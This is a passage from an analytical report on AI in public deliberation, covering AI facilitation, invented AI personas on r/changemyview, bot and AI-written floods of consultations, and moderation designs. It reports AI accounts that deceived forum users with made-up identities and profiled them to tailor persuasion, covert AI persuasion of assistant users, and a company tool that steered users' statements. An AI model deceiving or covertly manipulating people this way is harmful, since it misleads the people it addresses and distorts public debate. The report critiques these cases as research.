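| Draft X | 7 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Draft Y | 6 | 4 | 5.6 |

Draft X wins by four votes to one and also has the higher average. Draft Y would win under a rule that considers only the least satisfied member, which researchers tried in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The voting rule alone therefore does not protect a minority.

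In the experiments, the first statements gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than that. The critiques may explain the shift, since people who feel left out of a draft have more to criticise.

So minority views survived, on average. The researchers measured the weight of these views with embeddings, the kind of numerical representation that Habibi and colleagues used for tweets. Tessler and colleagues call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves a new framing of an issue rather than a mixture of the original opinions. A statement could also be close to a minority's position overall but omit its best argument.

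The ranking model could also weaken some people's votes, because language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the model predicts someone's preferences wrongly, the simulated election counts the wrong vote for them. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct mistakes.

A statement that has to please thousands of people might become short and bland. To avoid this, Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the tables' statements in stages. But if 5% of the residents held a minority view and tables were assigned at random, only about 40 tables would include any of them, and about nine would include two or more. If tables tended to leave out a lone dissenter's view, it could almost disappear before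 the second stage. Members could check the statements at each stage, but they would also need a way to restore any argument they found missing.

### Who agrees to take part

All of these experiments start with people who have agreed to join a discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked whether the use of AI affects the decision to join. In February 2025, they showed a representative sample of 1,850 German adults descriptions of tasks in a public deliberation, such as choosing a balanced group of participants, summarising contributions and checking facts. Each person saw six randomly chosen tasks, three to be performed by an AI and three by humans, and after each one rated their interest in taking part in the deliberation.

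Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI performed the task, compared with an average rating of 3.95. People also expected the AI-run discussions to be of lower quality. The fall in interest is only about 0.15 standard deviations, but small shifts can matter when few people join to begin with. Suppose the most interested 10% would accept an invitation to a human-run forum. If interest follows a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.30 points, only about 7.6% would join an AI-run one. Out of 1,000 people invited, about 76 would join instead of 100.

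The loss would be greater among people who see more risk in AI. The penalty grew by 0.13 points for each additional point on the scale of perceived AI risk, which implies a penalty of 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average and 0.04 for someone two points less worried. If equal numbers of both kinds of people were invited, and both were equally likely to join a human-run forum, the AI-run forum would have about five unworried members for every three worried ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide because it does not follow the familiar lines of education or social background. It would be a particular problem for a forum on AI policy, where it would skew the opinions represented.

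The experiment may exaggerate the penalty. Every participant saw both AI and human versions, which draws attention to the difference, whereas a real invitation would describe only one. Participants also didn't have to accept or refuse a real invitation.

People who have used AI facilitation often rate it well. Participants in the DeepMind experiments preferred it to having no facilitator. Vuk and colleagues contrast the German results with their own finding that an AI label made no significant difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience with AI facilitation might make people more supportive, but most people have to decide whether to join before they have used it.

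The favourable ratings are weaker evidence for this because of how participants were selected. Those in the charity and ArgumentBot experiments had signed up for paid online studies through a recruitment site, and ArgumentBot's label appeared only after the discussion had started. People who avoid a forum because they dislike AI would not answer its satisfaction survey, so the forum could get excellent ratings while driving them away.

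The city experiment offers a limited check on whether AI facilitators put people off, because participants learned before the discussion whether theirs would be an AI. The researchers had to discard seven groups with an AI facilitator and seven with no facilitator, for reasons such as a member staying silent or not finishing. They discarded 15 groups with a human facilitator, though those groups had an extra member who could drop out. Learning about the AI therefore doesn't seem to have made many people leave. But participants would have lost their payment by leaving, whereas people lose nothing by ignoring an invitation to a public forum.

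Organisers could measure the penalty directly by randomly sending each invitee one of two versions of a real invitation, either for a human-run forum or for an AI-run one. They would need about 2,200 invitations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 10% to 7.6%. They could then survey attendees and compare their attitudes to AI with those of people who declined.

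The choice of task might matter as much as the decision to use AI. The Germans rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking, but they were especially wary of AI summarising contributions, organising arguments and combining opinions. Combining opinions is the Habermas Machine's main purpose, so an assembly that used it might satisfy the people who attended but discourage others from attending.

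## Cases of undisclosed and mass AI participation

Outside planned group experiments, AI-written comments in political discussions have come from invented people, real people who wanted help with their wording, and organised campaigns that gave the public a writing tool. In the last two cases a real person chose to send the comment, though journalists and politicians have called all three kinds fake. A rule that excludes invented people may also exclude real people who used AI to write.

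### Invented people on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit community, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly joined these debates with AI-run accounts. They posted more than 1,700 comments, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, or about 14 a day.

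Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the researchers also used a second AI to search the posting histories of the people the bots were answering and try to infer their age, race, gender, location and political beliefs, so that the bots could tailor their arguments.

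In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted a comment about immigration. Its supposed author mentioned a Hispanic wife and in-laws from El Salvador and described how each had come to the United States legally, but none of these people existed. In their prompt, the researchers told the model not to lie about "facts and real events" but allowed it to make up a persona with past experiences.

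Personal stories carry weight in this kind of debate because other members can't check them. An invented story adds an argument and also seems to add a speaker, perhaps from a group that seldom speaks on the forum, even though no such person has spoken. Readers may also get a false idea of what the group thinks. ArgumentBot, by contrast, had no invented life story.

PC Gamer reported in a headline that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Willison doubts that this comparison is fair, because debaters who can invent a useful biography may do better than those who stick to the truth, whether they are human or AI. The setting also favoured persuasion, since everyone who posts on r/changemyview has asked for counterarguments. Users risk nothing by awarding a delta, and it shows only what they were willing to concede at the time.

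Hidden persuasion had a much smaller effect in a later experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave people an AI assistant that, for one group, argued an assigned side on universal basic income without disclosing it. The comparison groups received either no such persuasion or a single open attempt. After eight weeks, the stealth group's views had hardly changed. This does not refute the Reddit figures, because the assistant wasn't posing as a fellow citizen and its users had not asked anyone to challenge them. But it suggests that the Reddit figures are a poor guide to what bots would achieve elsewhere.

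### Consent, and how the experiment came to light

The Zurich researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the community on 26 April. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the persuasive tactics in the bots' comments, notes that the community objected most to the invented identities.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They had read every comment before posting it to check that it was harmless, so they had also approved the false biographies. The moderators replied that researchers did not need to experiment on people who had not consented. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions.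 That method avoids deceiving anyone, though it cannot show how real members would respond.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's chief legal officer described it as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands, and the researchers' draft paper was taken down.

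The moderators of a well-run forum with a rule against AI comments learned of the bots only because the researchers wrote to them. People trying to sway an election would not have told them. Maintaining dozens of convincing fake members with different backgrounds no longer takes a lot of human work.

The experiment measured whether the bots changed people's minds, but not whether other members wrote more or less once the bots had posted fluent answers.

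### Suspicion and false accusations

Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would now trust that they weren't talking to bots on r/changemyview, and whether the community could do its job without that trust. This is the most important question for participation, and the evidence on it is mostly anecdotal. In the comments on the Retraction Watch article, one reader wrote that they would stop letting anything they read online change their mind if such bots became common. Another wrote that Reddit was "basically 95% bots". A third had no doubt that the members of their small group for an old video game were human, because they knew many of them well.

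These comments suggest that the damage may be worst in large forums of strangers, which are also where people are most likely to meet opponents. Unlike a member of a community of friends, someone posting there about abortion for the first time has no one to vouch for them.

Forum members can also mistake humans for bots. Suppose that 10 of a forum's 1,000 commenters are bots, and that members accuse half of the bots and 5% of the humans. They will accuse 5 bots and about 50 humans, so about ten out of every eleven accusations will be false. The share of false accusations falls if bots are more common. With 200 bots among the 1,000 commenters, the same rates give 100 correct accusations and 40 false ones.

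A false accusation of being a bot resembles a wrongful removal, except that it comes from other users and the accused cannot appeal. It could most affect newcomers, who have no posting history, and people who use AI to correct their English. Party loyalty may make the problem worse, since participants in *Not our kind of crowd!* made partisan mistakes about which profiles were bots. Nobody in these cases counted how many people stopped writing after an accusation.

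Everyone on r/changemyview learned about the bots on a single day, through the announcement of 26 April, so researchers could use it to study the effect of suspicion. They could compare the number of regular members who commented each week before and after the announcement, then check whether similar debate communities changed as much over the same weeks. They would have to leave out people who arrived because of the news coverage. They could also count how often members accused each other of being bots, and check whether the accused came back.

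People don't necessarily mind an AI commenter they know about. On the Chinese social media platform Weibo, an AI account called CommentRobot replies to users' posts. Researchers found that other users engaged more with posts that received its replies, but the people who wrote those posts did not post more overall. Because CommentRobot's name identifies it as a bot, these findings are weak evidence of how people respond when they discover that a trusted member was never a real person.

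### The UK vaping consultation

Fake participants have a different effect in a formal consultation, where respondents usually write to officials rather than to one another. In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans to phase out smoking and restrict vapes, and received 118,756 responses over the next eight weeks. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials "unambiguously identified" 90,835 of these as the work of automated programs. Officials excluded those responses and analysed the other 27,921.

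Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later used a freedom of information request to examine the responses that officials had excluded. They published their study in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), almost all of the excluded responses focused on a single proposal, to restrict sales of disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the 90,835 excluded responses answered just three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions.

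Counting every response would have reversed the result. Maani and Gilmore calculated that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions, whereas 79.6% of valid respondents supported them. If every valid respondent answered the question, about 22,200 were in favour and 5,700 were not, so 16,500 fake objections would have produced a tie. Officials therefore needed to catch at least 82% of the fake responses to preserve the majority in favour.

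The evidence that the senders were bots is much stronger than the evidence that they used AI, although the Guardian called them AI bots. Every excluded response consisted only of multiple-choice answers. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), the form also gave people a text box of up to 300 words after each of these questions. A language model could have filled the boxes with thousands of different personal stories, but whoever sent the responses left them empty. A short script can select the same three answers repeatedly, and programmers could write such scripts long before chatbots existed. A chatbot may have written the script, but the released data contain no sign of it. Maani and Gilmore write of bots and automated responses and do not say what technology produced them.

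They also could not check whether the officials had classified the responses correctly. The government refused their first request, for all the responses, because of the cost. It refused a narrower request because it considered the technical and demographic data exempt from disclosure. They eventually received a summary table and a file with the content of the answers, but not the records they needed to confirm the classification, such as each response's arrival time and internet address.

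The government has described its reasoning only in outline. The excluded data did not fit the path that a person filling in the form by hand would have followed, and many responses were duplicates that arrived at high speed from a small number of addresses. These are good grounds for thinking that a program sent most of them, but some may have come from real people. Customers using a tablet in a vape shop, for example, would share an address and might all tick the same boxes. No one outside the department can tell whether some of the 27,921 valid responses came from a program that was harder to detect. Maani made a similar point to the Guardian.

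Nobody knows who was responsible. Maani and Gilmore think the scale and uniformity suggest a coordinated campaign, which would be consistent with the tobacco industry's past behaviour, but they say the information they received does not identify a source or sponsor. The rules did give a tobacco company a reason to hide its involvement, since its objection would count only if it seemed to come from an ordinary member of the public. Respondents had to declare any links to the industry, and 307 did. The government summarised their opinions but disregarded them when it decided its policy, because an international treaty on tobacco control requires it to protect health policy from the industry.

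The simulations in which a few bots tip a whole network do not apply here, because respondents could not see the running total and so could not be intimidated by a false majority. The main danger was that the fake responses would outweigh the real ones. The exclusion dealt with that, but it did not make the remaining responses representative. Youth vaping was one of the two topics in the consultation's title, but only 248 of the 27,025 individuals who responded (about 1%) were aged 13 to 17, compared with nearly 6% of the population. People aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of respondents and 8.7% of the population.

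### Philip Morris's writing tool

In 2026, real people sent AI-written statements to a European Commission consultation on revising the European Union's tobacco laws. Philip Morris International, which makes cigarettes and heated tobacco, put up posters in tobacco shops with the slogan "Your Voice Your Choice" and a QR code that led to an AI tool. Users answered some multiple-choice questions, and the tool wrote a first-person statement that they could send to the Commission, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules*.

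The EU tobacco consultation received more than 80,000 responses, while 97% of such consultations attract fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcasters NOS and Pointer ran about 65,000 of the responses, from 15 countries, through an AI detector called Pangram. It classified 35% as almost certainly written entirely by AI (Torbidoni, 2026, *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation*), though DutchNews gives about 30%. Among the 786 Dutch responses, it classified 71% this way.

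A detector can estimate whether software wrote a text, but not whose software it was or whether the sender agreed with the text. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) distinguishes people who used a chatbot to express their own opinion from people who sent a manufacturer's ready-made one. The committee, a French campaign group, then says that almost all the AI-written responses came from the Philip Morris tool. Pointer's own claim, as Torbidoni quotes it, is only that the vast majority of the Dutch responses "appear to be linked" to the campaign.

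The better evidence against the tool concerns its design. It offered users eleven "important aspects" of the subject to choose from, of which ten were arguments against stricter rules and one was in favour. In at least 50 cases it also added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. A group of Dutch lung specialists complained that the tool gave no help to people who wanted the new rules.

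Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text, decide what to include and choose whether to send it. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens. This defence is partly persuasive, because a smoker who dislikes the new rules has a right to object and may find it hard to write to the Commission in formal language. The people who sent the responses were real and many presumably meant what they sent, although DutchNews calls the responses fake. The company also denied steering anyone, which is hard to reconcile with a menu that offered ten arguments on one side and one on the other.

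Like the writing assistant in the high-street example, the tool probably drew in many people who had never answered a consultation before. A count of participants would therefore make the consultation look very successful at engaging the public. Participation would also look very equal on the Gini coefficient, because each new participant would normally have sent one response. But these people were largely one company's customers, and their arguments were limited to what the company had put in the tool.

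Organised campaigns sent mass responses to public consultations before AI. When the UK consulted on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of the 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Officials can group ten thousand copies of one letter and read it once, but if AI rewords each copy, the letters look like separate opinions until somebody compares them.

Dutch politicians objected mainly to the use of citizens as messengers. *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (Synhaeve, 2026), a motion in the Dutch parliament, said the tool turned citizens on a large scale into a channel for the manufacturers' commercial position. It also said British American Tobacco used a similar tool. DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog later ruled that the campaign broke the ban on tobacco advertising, partly because the texts portrayed the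 company's products favourably. That ruling depends on the special rules for tobacco, so a supermarket or a housing charity could probably offer a similar tool without breaking any advertising law.

The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses. Discounting nothing would reward the company with the most posters, but discounting everything a detector flags would also discount a Portuguese shopkeeper who wrote her own argument and asked a chatbot to tidy it up.

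Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects 'Coordinated' Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* describes an earlier consultation, on tobacco tax, in which thousands of mostly anonymous responses repeating the industry's arguments arrived in the last hours. The Commission believes that other responses falsely carried the names of public health experts, but it did not identify the senders. If so, the false responses harm those experts directly by putting them on the record as supporting something they may have spent a career opposing.

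### Ordinary people with AI help

Most people who use AI to write to the government want to get a benefit, an answer or a say, and are not part of any campaign. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help of this kind. An AI can explain a rule in plain language, tell people what they may be entitled to, or draft a formal complaint. Each of these removes an obstacle that used to keep some people from applying.

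When many people get this help at once, the office receiving their requests may struggle to keep up. Schmitz and colleagues define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI and substantially strains a service. They looked for examples in 12 countries. A language model listed 2,288 services that might be affected. Models then searched the web for evidence on each one, and the first author checked the results. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three criteria.

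In 87% of the cases, people had used language models to produce large amounts of text and had done the rest of the process by hand. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. Half of the cases involved both more requests and longer or more complicated ones. The table shows some examples and what the authorities did or considered doing.

| Service | What happened | Response |
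|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information requests, Australia | A wave of AI-generated requests | Considered bringing back fees |
| Consultation on the energy plan, Japan | More and longer comments | Blocked some internet addresses and dismissed comments in batches |
| Comments on local plans, UK | More and longer comments | Used AI to analyse the sentiment of comments |
| Objections to property valuations, Netherlands | More and longer objections | Stopped intermediaries collecting fees on some of them |
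| Disability benefit, Brazil | AI-generated medical certificates | Improved detection of fake certificates |

Schmitz and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these surges. Some began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for several years. They argue that the general pattern could be wrong only if the officials and outside sources were all independently mistaken. But the mistakes need not be independent, which weakens this argument. Officials in different countries read the same news about AI, and it is more comfortable to blame a backlog on chatbot letters than on a shortage of staff. But the method also misses any surge that nobody publicly attributed to AI, so it could also undercount.

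Little of the sample concerns deliberation in the strict sense. The largest group, 19 cases, concerned courts and legal services. Only about 23 of the 84 cases involved channels such as consultations, complaints to regulators and requests for information, and ten of those were complaints. The researchers expect the greatest risk where a successful request is worth money and the paperwork used to deter people. By that reasoning, courts should expect a large influx of ordinary claimants, while consultations, which earn individual respondents nothing, are more at risk from organisations with money at stake.

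### Whether AI-assisted complaints succeed

More submissions help people only if some of them succeed. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, attributed a 55% rise in cases in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. People who lose a benefit decision now challenge it more often because doing so is easy, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that this has improved their chances.

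That finding leaves several possibilities open. Suppose 1,000 people used to bring claims and 400 won. If AI brings in 550 more claimants who win at the same rate, another 220 people receive money they were entitled to, even though the success rate hasn't risen. If the newcomers win only 10% of the time, 55 of them benefit and the other 495 make the queue longer for everyone. The overall success rate would then fall from 40% to about 29%, and a newspaper could report that AI makes claims worse when it had only brought in people with weaker claims.

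It is also unclear who the new claimants are. Researchers have observed a rise in people representing themselves in US federal courts. This could mean that AI is helping people who can't afford a lawyer, as some hope, or that the increase comes from confident, educated people who enjoy fighting institutions. To tell these apart, researchers would have to link submissions to each submitter's income, education and past use of the service, and then follow each case to its decision. Petitions need a different measure, because a well-written one can gather signatures and still change nothing.

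A consultation comes closest to succeeding when an official reads an argument and has to answer it. An AI could help with that by finding the relevant paragraph of a 300-page plan, which might help a resident more than improving their prose would.

### Fees, limits and batch dismissals

Governments had responded explicitly to AI in 56% of the cases. In 14 cases they made submitting harder, for instance by restricting access. In 21 they introduced their own AI tools, usually for a single step such as sorting. In 13 they made small changes to the design of the service. Schmitz and colleagues found the strain moderate so far, and they expect measures like these to control most floods of submissions.

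They are more worried about how the quickest remedies affect access. An agency that already takes payments can introduce a fee within weeks, whereas redesigning a service can take years. But fees, in-person appointments and the closure of online forms deter people who are poor, unfamiliar with computers or otherwise vulnerable more than others. Many of the people whom AI help was bringing in belong to these groups.

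Suppose 1,000 people respond to a consultation, 200 of them on low incomes, and the council starts charging a small fee. If the fee deters 5% of the better-off respondents and 40% of the poorer ones, the total falls by only 12%, to 880, but the share of respondents on low incomes drops from 20% to about 14%. A company that wanted to send 500 responses could pay the fee 500 times and treat it as a marketing expense.

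Fees also do little to limit length, since someone who has paid once can still attach 4,000 pages. A limit on the number of submissions has the same weakness, and it works only if the office can tell people apart. This is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services. A word limit would address length and cost the respondent nothing, but it would also constrain a local group with a long and legitimate technical objection.

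Dismissing comments in batches, as authorities in Germany and Japan have done, saves the most work. It is reasonable for identical letters, provided somebody answers the argument they share. It is harder to decide which AI-written comments belong in the same batch. A farmer objecting to a wind farm might use the same chatbot as a thousand campaigners and get the same opening paragraphs. He might then add a sentence about a spring on his land that the developer's survey missed. An official who sorted the comments by overall similarity would dismiss his with the rest.

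## Tests of designs meant to keep participation broad

Fees and batch dismissals save officials work partly by discouraging people from taking part. Other designs try to control abuse, domination or fakery without discouraging them. Researchers have tested the mildest of these designs, such as prompts and reordering, on large numbers of users. Governments and companies have introduced the strictest, identity checks, but there is much less evidence about who stops speaking as a result.

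### Reordering comments instead of deleting them

Sites can move uncivil comments instead of removing them. In *Resolving the Ethical Tension Between Creating a Civil Environment and Facilitating Free Expression Online*, Yadin, Yahav and colleagues (2023) tested whether the position of uncivil comments affects what people write next. They showed 1,000 Americans a news article with four civil comments. Most participants also saw two uncivil comments, placed at the top, in the middle or at the end. Everyone then had to write a comment. In a separate study, the researchers asked 1,004 people whether they would comment if they saw the post on social media.

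| Position of the uncivil comments | New comments that were uncivil | People who said they would comment |
|---|---|---|
| None shown | 17.5% | 10.4% |
| Top | 24.7% | 12.7% |
| Middle | 20.7% | 8.3% |
| End | 27.7% | 10.1% |

Yadin and colleagues recommend placing civil comments first and last and uncivil ones in between. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that rudeness at either end of a thread spreads, but weaker evidence that it spreads less from the middle. The difference between the middle and the top could easily be due to chance, and the difference between the middle and the end is borderline statistically significant.

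The researchers also conclude that the order of comments doesn't affect how many people comment, but their study was too small to show that. Willingness to comment was 4.4 percentage points lower with the uncivil comments in the middle than at the top. With about 250 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from a rise of one point to a fall of nearly ten.

Reordering keeps every argument on the page, and participants recognised the uncivil comments about as often wherever they appeared. But participants saw only six comments, all on one screen. Few readers reach the middle of a 300-comment thread, so moving a comment there could be almost the same as deleting it. The writer might never find out that it was moved, which avoids the chilling effect of a warning but also leaves them unable to appeal.

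Someone also has to decide which comments are uncivil, and the three people who labelled the new comments agreed poorly at first. They scored 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and settled their differences by discussion. Software that ranks comments by tone can misjudge dialect or reclaimed slurs, just as software that deletes comments can.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in a much larger test. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. One version moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and moved down insults and moral outrage. The researchers had to drop their nuance classifier because it mostly detected long comments, and their profanity classifier because it flagged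 too many constructive comments. Moving down moral outrage carries a similar risk because it could also move down angry accounts of racism.

That version slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.042 standard deviations. Across all five versions tested, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, so reordering doesn't have to drive readers away. The main results cover attitudes and time spent, not who comments. The extension also changed only the participants' own screens, so people whose comments it moved down kept nearly all their other readers. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote, which could be used to check whether the new order led people who had been silent to start posting.

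A site can also arrange comments by argument instead of tone. Yadin and colleagues describe an experiment by Peacock and others that replaced a single column of comments with three columns and supplied arguments for and against the issue. People posted more comments, and their comments were more relevant and better supported. With this layout, nobody has to judge who is being rude, but whoever writes the starting arguments has a lot of influence over the discussion.

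### Asking people to reconsider

A prompt shown before posting lets the writer decide whether to change the post. In early 2021, Twitter tested one on 219,052 people who were about to send a reply that its software had flagged as offensive. Twitter asked half of them whether they wanted to review the reply and gave them buttons to edit it, delete it or send it anyway. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports that people sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Over six weeks, the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group.

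Their total number of replies rose by an estimated 1.3%, and the margin of error rules out a fall of much more than 1%. This is some of the best evidence that a measure against abuse need not reduce how much people say. It also helps separate fear of a penalty from discomfort at being singled out. The prompt was personal and immediate, like the warnings Penney thought would chill speech most, but it threatened no penalty. Schauer's account would predict little silence in that case.

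A false positive also does little harm. Twitter had people check a sample of replies that qualified for the prompt, and they judged 5% not to be toxic. The prompt would have delayed the writers of such replies by a few seconds, whereas deletion would have removed the whole comment. If a reply does need rewording, the writer does it, so the argument remains theirs, unlike in the automatic rewriting that Habibi and colleagues tried.

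However, the average reveals little about people who seldom post. Users in the experiment sent about 200 replies each in six weeks, or nearly five a day. If the prompt had deterred people who reply twice a month, the total would hardly have changed. People also became more likely to send their replies unchanged each time they saw a prompt.

Reddit has tested a stricter version that can block a post until the writer fixes it. Moderators write the rules, and the software checks a draft as the writer types. In r/AskReddit, for example, a title must end with a question mark. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024), in *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, randomly gave the feature to half of 97,616 people who started drafting a post in 33 communities.

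| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Posts started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Posts submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Posts that stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with guidance submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number that stayed up was about 5% higher because moderators and their software removed some 8,200 fewer. The effects were similar for newcomers, who made up just over half of the sample. Whether guidance appears to reduce or increase participation therefore depends on whether a platform counts submitted posts or surviving ones.

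Neither count measures how many people managed to post, since some may have given up while others posted more. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that among people who submitted at least one post, those with guidance were active in the community on 14% more days. But guidance had probably already discouraged the least committed people from submitting, so the two groups of posters were no longer alike. Across everyone in the experiment, including those who gave up, days active fell by 1.4%, which could be due to chance.

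Reddit's logs include posts that people started and abandoned, so the study captured one kind of silence that usually goes unrecorded. A political forum could use the same kind of data to check whether a prompt about tone makes first-time writers give up before posting.

Most rules in the experiment were simple ones about things like format or banned keywords. The researchers suggest that machine-learning models could enforce broader rules such as "Be kind". That would be riskier, because a model that misclassified a comment could stop it from appearing, and the writer would have to guess which words to change.

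### Explaining removals and hearing appeals

A platform that removes a post can tell the user why. In a survey of 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed, 37% did not understand the reason and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. People who consider a removal fair are more likely to say they would post again, but they may also differ from others in temperament or in what they posted.

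Data on behaviour are less encouraging. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people who received explanations had fewer posts removed later but also posted less. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) also reports that Reddit users broke the rules less often after a removal. Compliance could improve because people learn the rules, because some of them give up, or both.

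Jhaver and colleagues argue that the benefit of publicly explaining removals goes to onlookers, who far outnumber the people whose posts moderators remove. They studied nearly 10,000 members of r/AskReddit and r/science who had commented in threads with a public removal explanation, and compared them with similar members of the same communities. Over the next six months, the onlookers posted more often than the comparison group, and a larger share of their posts were comments. Moderators removed the two groups' posts at about the same rate.

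A simpler explanation for the increase is how the two groups were chosen. The onlookers were, by definition, still commenting in June 2022, when the explanations appeared, while the comparison group only had to have posted at some point in the previous six months. The comparison group could therefore include people who had lost interest in March, and they would naturally post less after June than people who were still active then. The result fits the idea that visible, well-explained moderation encourages people, but it is weak evidence for it.

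The evidence on removal explanations also doesn't come from political forums. Jhaver and colleagues had planned to include r/politics, which has more than eight million members, but found no public removal explanations there. A political community could provide much better evidence by introducing explanations in randomly chosen threads.

Who sends the explanation also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that the earlier result, that people withdraw least after a removal by a bot, held within each category of offence, and the difference was largest for harmful or illegal content. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because bots handle trivial offences, although the categories are broad and bots may still handle the milder cases in each. It also makes it harder to assume that a human name on the notice will keep people posting. Earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues found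 that removals seemed less fair when the explanation pointed people to general guidelines.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for removals and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. But human moderators have limited time, and many appeals are abusive. In a four-month randomised experiment in a Reddit community of over 29 million members, some users had to provide more information before a moderator would see their appeal. Moderators saw only 30% of these users' appeals, and fewer than 10% of the toxic ones, but granted about as many appeals as they did in the control group.

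So a little friction may discourage insincere appeals without deterring many deserving people. The equal totals of successful appeals don't prove this, because different people may have succeeded. Someone who writes English with difficulty might abandon a form that a practised arguer completes in a minute, and the arguer's extra information might win an appeal that would otherwise have failed. The experiment measured moderators' workload and decisions. To learn whether appeals keep participation broad, researchers would have to count how many people post again after winning one, after losing one and after having no chance to appeal.

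### Limits on how much one person can say

Prompts and explanations do little about people who dominate a discussion politely. Enríquez and colleagues argue that unlimited commenting lets a few voices crowd out the rest and that reply buttons encourage personal attacks. They recommend platforms built for deliberation, such as Pol.is and deliberation.io. Such platforms have features such as limits on how often people comment, requirements to consider others' views before adding one's own, and charts of where opinions agree and differ. Their position paper does not test these features against alternatives.

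A cap on comments per person will make participation look more equal, because it cuts off the top of the distribution. Suppose ten people comment in a thread, six of them once each and the others 2, 4, 8 and 20 times. The Gini coefficient is about 0.6. If the forum allows only three comments each and nobody else changes their behaviour, the coefficient falls to about 0.26, and the most active person's share of the comments drops from half to less than a fifth. But the same ten people are speaking, and the thread has shrunk from 40 comments to 17. A cap broadens participation only if quieter readers comment more, and the coefficient alone can't show whether they do.

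The missing 23 comments might have been repetitive, or they might have contained the only answers to someone's objections. On r/changemyview, where posters are expected to respond to everyone who challenges their opinion, a cap of three comments would end most debates early.

Naver introduced almost exactly this rule in April 2018, limiting each account to three comments on an article, after a scandal in which a blogger's group had used software to push up political comments. The data that Kim and Noh analysed cover the years before and after, so researchers could check whether the number of different commenters rose or only the number of comments fell. Other changes at Naver around that time would complicate the comparison. The scandal also exposed a weakness in caps. They apply to accounts, not people, so someone with 50 accounts can still post 150 comments on an article.

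Pol.is removes direct replies. Participants submit short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. This should help people who are willing to take a position but not to write. In the subreddit survey by Zhao and colleagues, many participants would have upvoted a minority view that they weren't willing to post. Removing replies also makes it harder for a group to attack one person. But nobody can ask a follow-up question or answer a misleading claim directly, so a false statement can collect votes while its correction appears as a separate statement that different people see.

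The way the platform condenses statements also affects what readers see. Enríquez and colleagues warn that summaries written by language models often underrepresent minority viewpoints. A minority could therefore have an equal chance to speak and vote on such a platform, but its best argument could still be missing from the report that officials read.

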